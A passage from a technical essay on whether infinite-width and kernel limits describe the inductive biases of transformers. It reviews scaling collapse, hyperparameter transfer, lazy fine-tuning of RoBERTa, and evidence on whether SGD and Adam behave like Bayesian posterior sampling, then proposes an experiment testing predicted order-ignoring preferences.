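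There may be a different limit in which model size and training time grow together. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu et al., 2025) reports that the loss curves of models of different sizes, including transformers, coincide when each is rescaled so that its final compute and final loss equal 1. Each model was trained for about as long as is compute-efficient for its size. With a decaying learning rate, the rescaled curves of different sizes differed less than the curves of one model trained with different random seeds. This is good evidence that models behave regularly when size and training time grow together, but it doesn't support the equations of a fixed-time limit. The rescaling also removes the differences in final loss between models.

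### What matching losses and learning rates can show

Hyperparameter transfer, where settings tuned on a small model also work well on a large one, is another type of evidence. Greg Yang and colleagues showed in 2021 that under muP, the best learning rate hardly changes with width. We would expect this if wide networks approach a common limit, because if their training curves converge at every learning rate, the best learning rate normally converges too.

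Learning-rate transfer across depth does not guarantee that every layer learns features. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey and colleagues (2025) compare scaling rules for deep transformers and argue that a rule can achieve this transfer while leaving layers close to their linear approximation, so that they make little use of their nonlinearity. Their own rule, CompleteP, divides each layer's contribution by the depth D and achieves transfer while every layer continues to learn features. Learning rates can therefore transfer in two limits with quite different internal representations, and the inductive biases may differ too.

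Matching losses are also weak evidence that two models compute the same function. Two classifiers that each get two of 100 test items wrong have the same accuracy, but there are 4,950 possible pairs of wrong items. Average loss can also hide differences on rare inputs. If only one token in 10,000 is relevant to a preference, and two models differ by one nat on those tokens alone, their average losses differ by only 0.0001 nats. The test set may also contain no relevant cases, just as strings of nine symbols cannot distinguish the middle-symbol rule from the fifth-symbol rule.

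### Fine-tuning as a kernel method

Even if a transformer learns features when trained from scratch, it might train lazily during fine-tuning, when developers continue training it on a small dataset for a particular task. If the weights barely move, the tangent kernel at the start of fine-tuning should describe what the model learns.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label, and five random training sets for each. In most experiments, they framed the task as filling in a missing word. To classify a film review, for instance, the model chose "great" or "terrible" to fill a blank in a sentence added after the review.

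A task counted as solved by the kernel if kernel regression reached at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning itself counted as lazy only if a linear approximation of the model also achieved at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the kernel stayed similar, with an average relative change below 2.

The kernel solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning was consistently lazy on eight of them. The fit was best for sentiment in reviews. Five tasks consistently failed to show lazy behaviour:

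- TREC, which sorts questions by type
- MNLI and SNLI, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither
- QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them
- MPQA, which asks whether a short phrase is positive or negative.

With 64 examples per label and stochastic gradient descent, fine-tuning reached 89.7% on SST-2, a sentiment task, and the kernel reached 89.2%. The gap was larger on TREC, where fine-tuning reached 93.2% and the kernel 77.8%, and on SNLI, where they reached 77.3% and 65.5%.

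Malladi and colleagues suspect that the added text explains the difference. They prove that fine-tuning becomes lazy as the width grows if an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve the task, since little is then left to learn. For TREC, the added text was just a colon, which barely indicates the task. When they attached a new classifier instead of adding text, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning grew from about 3 to as much as 16 percentage points on some tasks.

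The researchers point out that the count of eight depends on thresholds they chose by hand. A kernel entry could nearly triple, a relative change of just under 2, and still count as fixed. The evidence also comes from one model and very small training sets.

These results support the lazy limit only for the last stage of training. The kernel is computed from pretrained weights, so most of the preferences it encodes were learned in pretraining. The symmetry argument of Lavie and colleagues is about random weights, so it doesn't imply that a pretrained kernel treats all positions alike.

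### Random sampling, SGD and Adam

Many calculations of inductive bias assume that training draws a model from the Bayesian posterior, which is the prior updated on the training data. Gradient descent with added noise (Langevin training) eventually does this. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is also noisy, because each step uses a random batch of examples. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would be equivalent to Langevin training if its noise were equally strong in all directions and constant throughout training. In general, nothing ensures that batch noise meets either condition.

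Even with the right kind of noise, training may stop too soon. If a barrier separates two solutions, the time a Langevin process takes to cross it grows roughly like e^(B/τ), where B is the barrier's height and τ is the noise strength. For B = 1 and τ = 0.05, this factor is about 500 million. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), which develops a Bayesian theory of how copying heads emerge, notes that the order of the limits matters. If the noise goes to zero first, training stays in the solution it reaches from its starting weights, but if training time goes to infinity first, the starting weights no longer matter. In the model of Cui and colleagues, the order could determine whether training reaches a positional or a semantic solution.

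The evidence that SGD nevertheless resembles sampling comes mainly from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. In their main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned from 10,000 images to tell even digits from odd. They treated the network's answers on 100 test images as its function, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. They trained the network a million times from random starts and drew a million samples from the matching Gaussian process.

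A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and Gaussian-process sampling. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional and recurrent networks, and for Adam and other optimisers. They conclude that most of the inductive bias is present before training. The tangent kernel, which is supposed to describe gradient descent, did worse, as the functions it found covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs.

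The probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, which is impressive given that they spanned 30 orders of magnitude. But a factor of ten is also the difference between a function that a network learns in 5% of runs and one it learns in half of them. The number of matching functions also overstates the evidence. Mingard and colleagues observed that errors on different images were nearly independent, so the probability of a function is roughly a product of 100 separate probabilities, and most of the agreement may reflect which images are hard.

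Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that this method relies on infinite width to estimate the posterior. They sampled finite networks directly by drawing random weights until a network fitted all its training labels, which is feasible only for very small training sets. In one experiment with small convolutional networks and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, the random networks that fitted all the labels had an average test accuracy of 82.8%.

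SGD did only slightly better, at 83.6%, when it started from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in an earlier study by Chiang and colleagues that had favoured the sampling view. With a standard initialisation, it reached 96.3%. Peleg and Hein explain that large initial weights produce large outputs, so the loss is tiny as soon as the network labels every training image correctly. Training then almost stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some of the images.

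Making the networks wider improved those trained with SGD but had little effect on the random networks, whereas making them deeper harmed both in a similar way. For these small networks, the benefit of width therefore came from the optimiser, while the architecture accounted for the harm from depth. A theory that equates inductive bias with the prior would not explain the benefit of width.

Random sampling can still generalise well on its own. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study fully connected networks drawn uniformly from all those that fit the training data. Suppose a small network of width w₀ and depth D₀ can compute the target. If the sampled network has width d and depth D, its error is at most about

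w₀ D₀ d D / P,

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The large network can reproduce the small one in a great many ways, so such solutions take up a large share of the possible weights. For w₀ = 10, D₀ = 2, d = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 200,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. The theorem shows that an architecture can favour simple targets without help from the optimiser, but it doesn't show that SGD draws from the same distribution.

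*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) says that training a real network is likely not equivalent to sampling from the posterior, and uses that equivalence only as a starting point for weaker claims. The evidence seems to support this position. Sampling can predict which functions are very unlikely, but smaller differences in probability between functions may depend on the optimiser. None of the experiments by Mingard and colleagues or Peleg and Hein described here used transformers.

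Adam raises a further problem, because it changes the kernel even in the lazy limit. Early in training, with a small learning rate, Adam moves each weight by about the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues show that the tangent kernel then becomes

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)),

where f is the network's output and the sign applies to each entry of the gradient. This kernel is not even symmetric in x and x′. They also cite work by Littwin and Yang which found that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large. Eigenvalues calculated for gradient descent therefore need a separate check before anyone applies them to a model trained with Adam.

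### A convincing test of a predicted preference

The preference for functions that ignore token order gives a falsifiable prediction, which a good test needs. For a context of T bits, let D_R be the dimension of the representation (T − k, k). A permutation-symmetric kernel needs at least D_R/2 examples to learn half of a function in this representation, even without label noise.

| Function | Minimum at T = 20 | Minimum at T = 40 |
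|---|---|---|
| k = 1, such as x₁ − x₂ | 10 | 20 |
| k = 2, such as (x₁ − x₂)(x₃ − x₄) | 85 | 370 |
| k = 3, such as (x₁ − x₂)(x₃ − x₄)(x₅ − x₆) | 475 | 4,550 |

Researchers could train finite transformers on each target and measure how much of it they learn. They should average the product of the network's output and the target over new random inputs, then divide by the average square of the target. Unlike a loss, this ratio shows which part of the function the network has learned. If transformers regularly learned half of the k = 3 target from 1,000 examples at T = 40, the lazy limit's prediction would be wrong for them. A feature-learning network might well do this, since it could learn to attend to the six relevant positions. The test would therefore distinguish between the lazy and feature-learning limits, which the finite-network experiment of Lavie and colleagues could not do.

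The networks would need to span at least three widths and three numbers of heads, varied separately, with enough random seeds to measure the spread in results. Each sweep should run once with a fixed number of steps and once with more steps for larger models. Each should also cover several context lengths T, because the size at which a limit becomes accurate may depend on T. The quadratic bound of Davidovich and Ringel, for example, assumes that this dependence is weak.

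The first networks should match the theory exactly, including Langevin training if the theory assumes it, so that the researchers can find the cause of any failure. They could then make one change at a time, switching to SGD and Adam, adding residual connections, normalisation and a causal mask, and replacing random bits with text. If the ranking of the three targets held until the causal mask was added, for instance, the likely cause would be the lost symmetry between positions, and more width would not restore the ranking.
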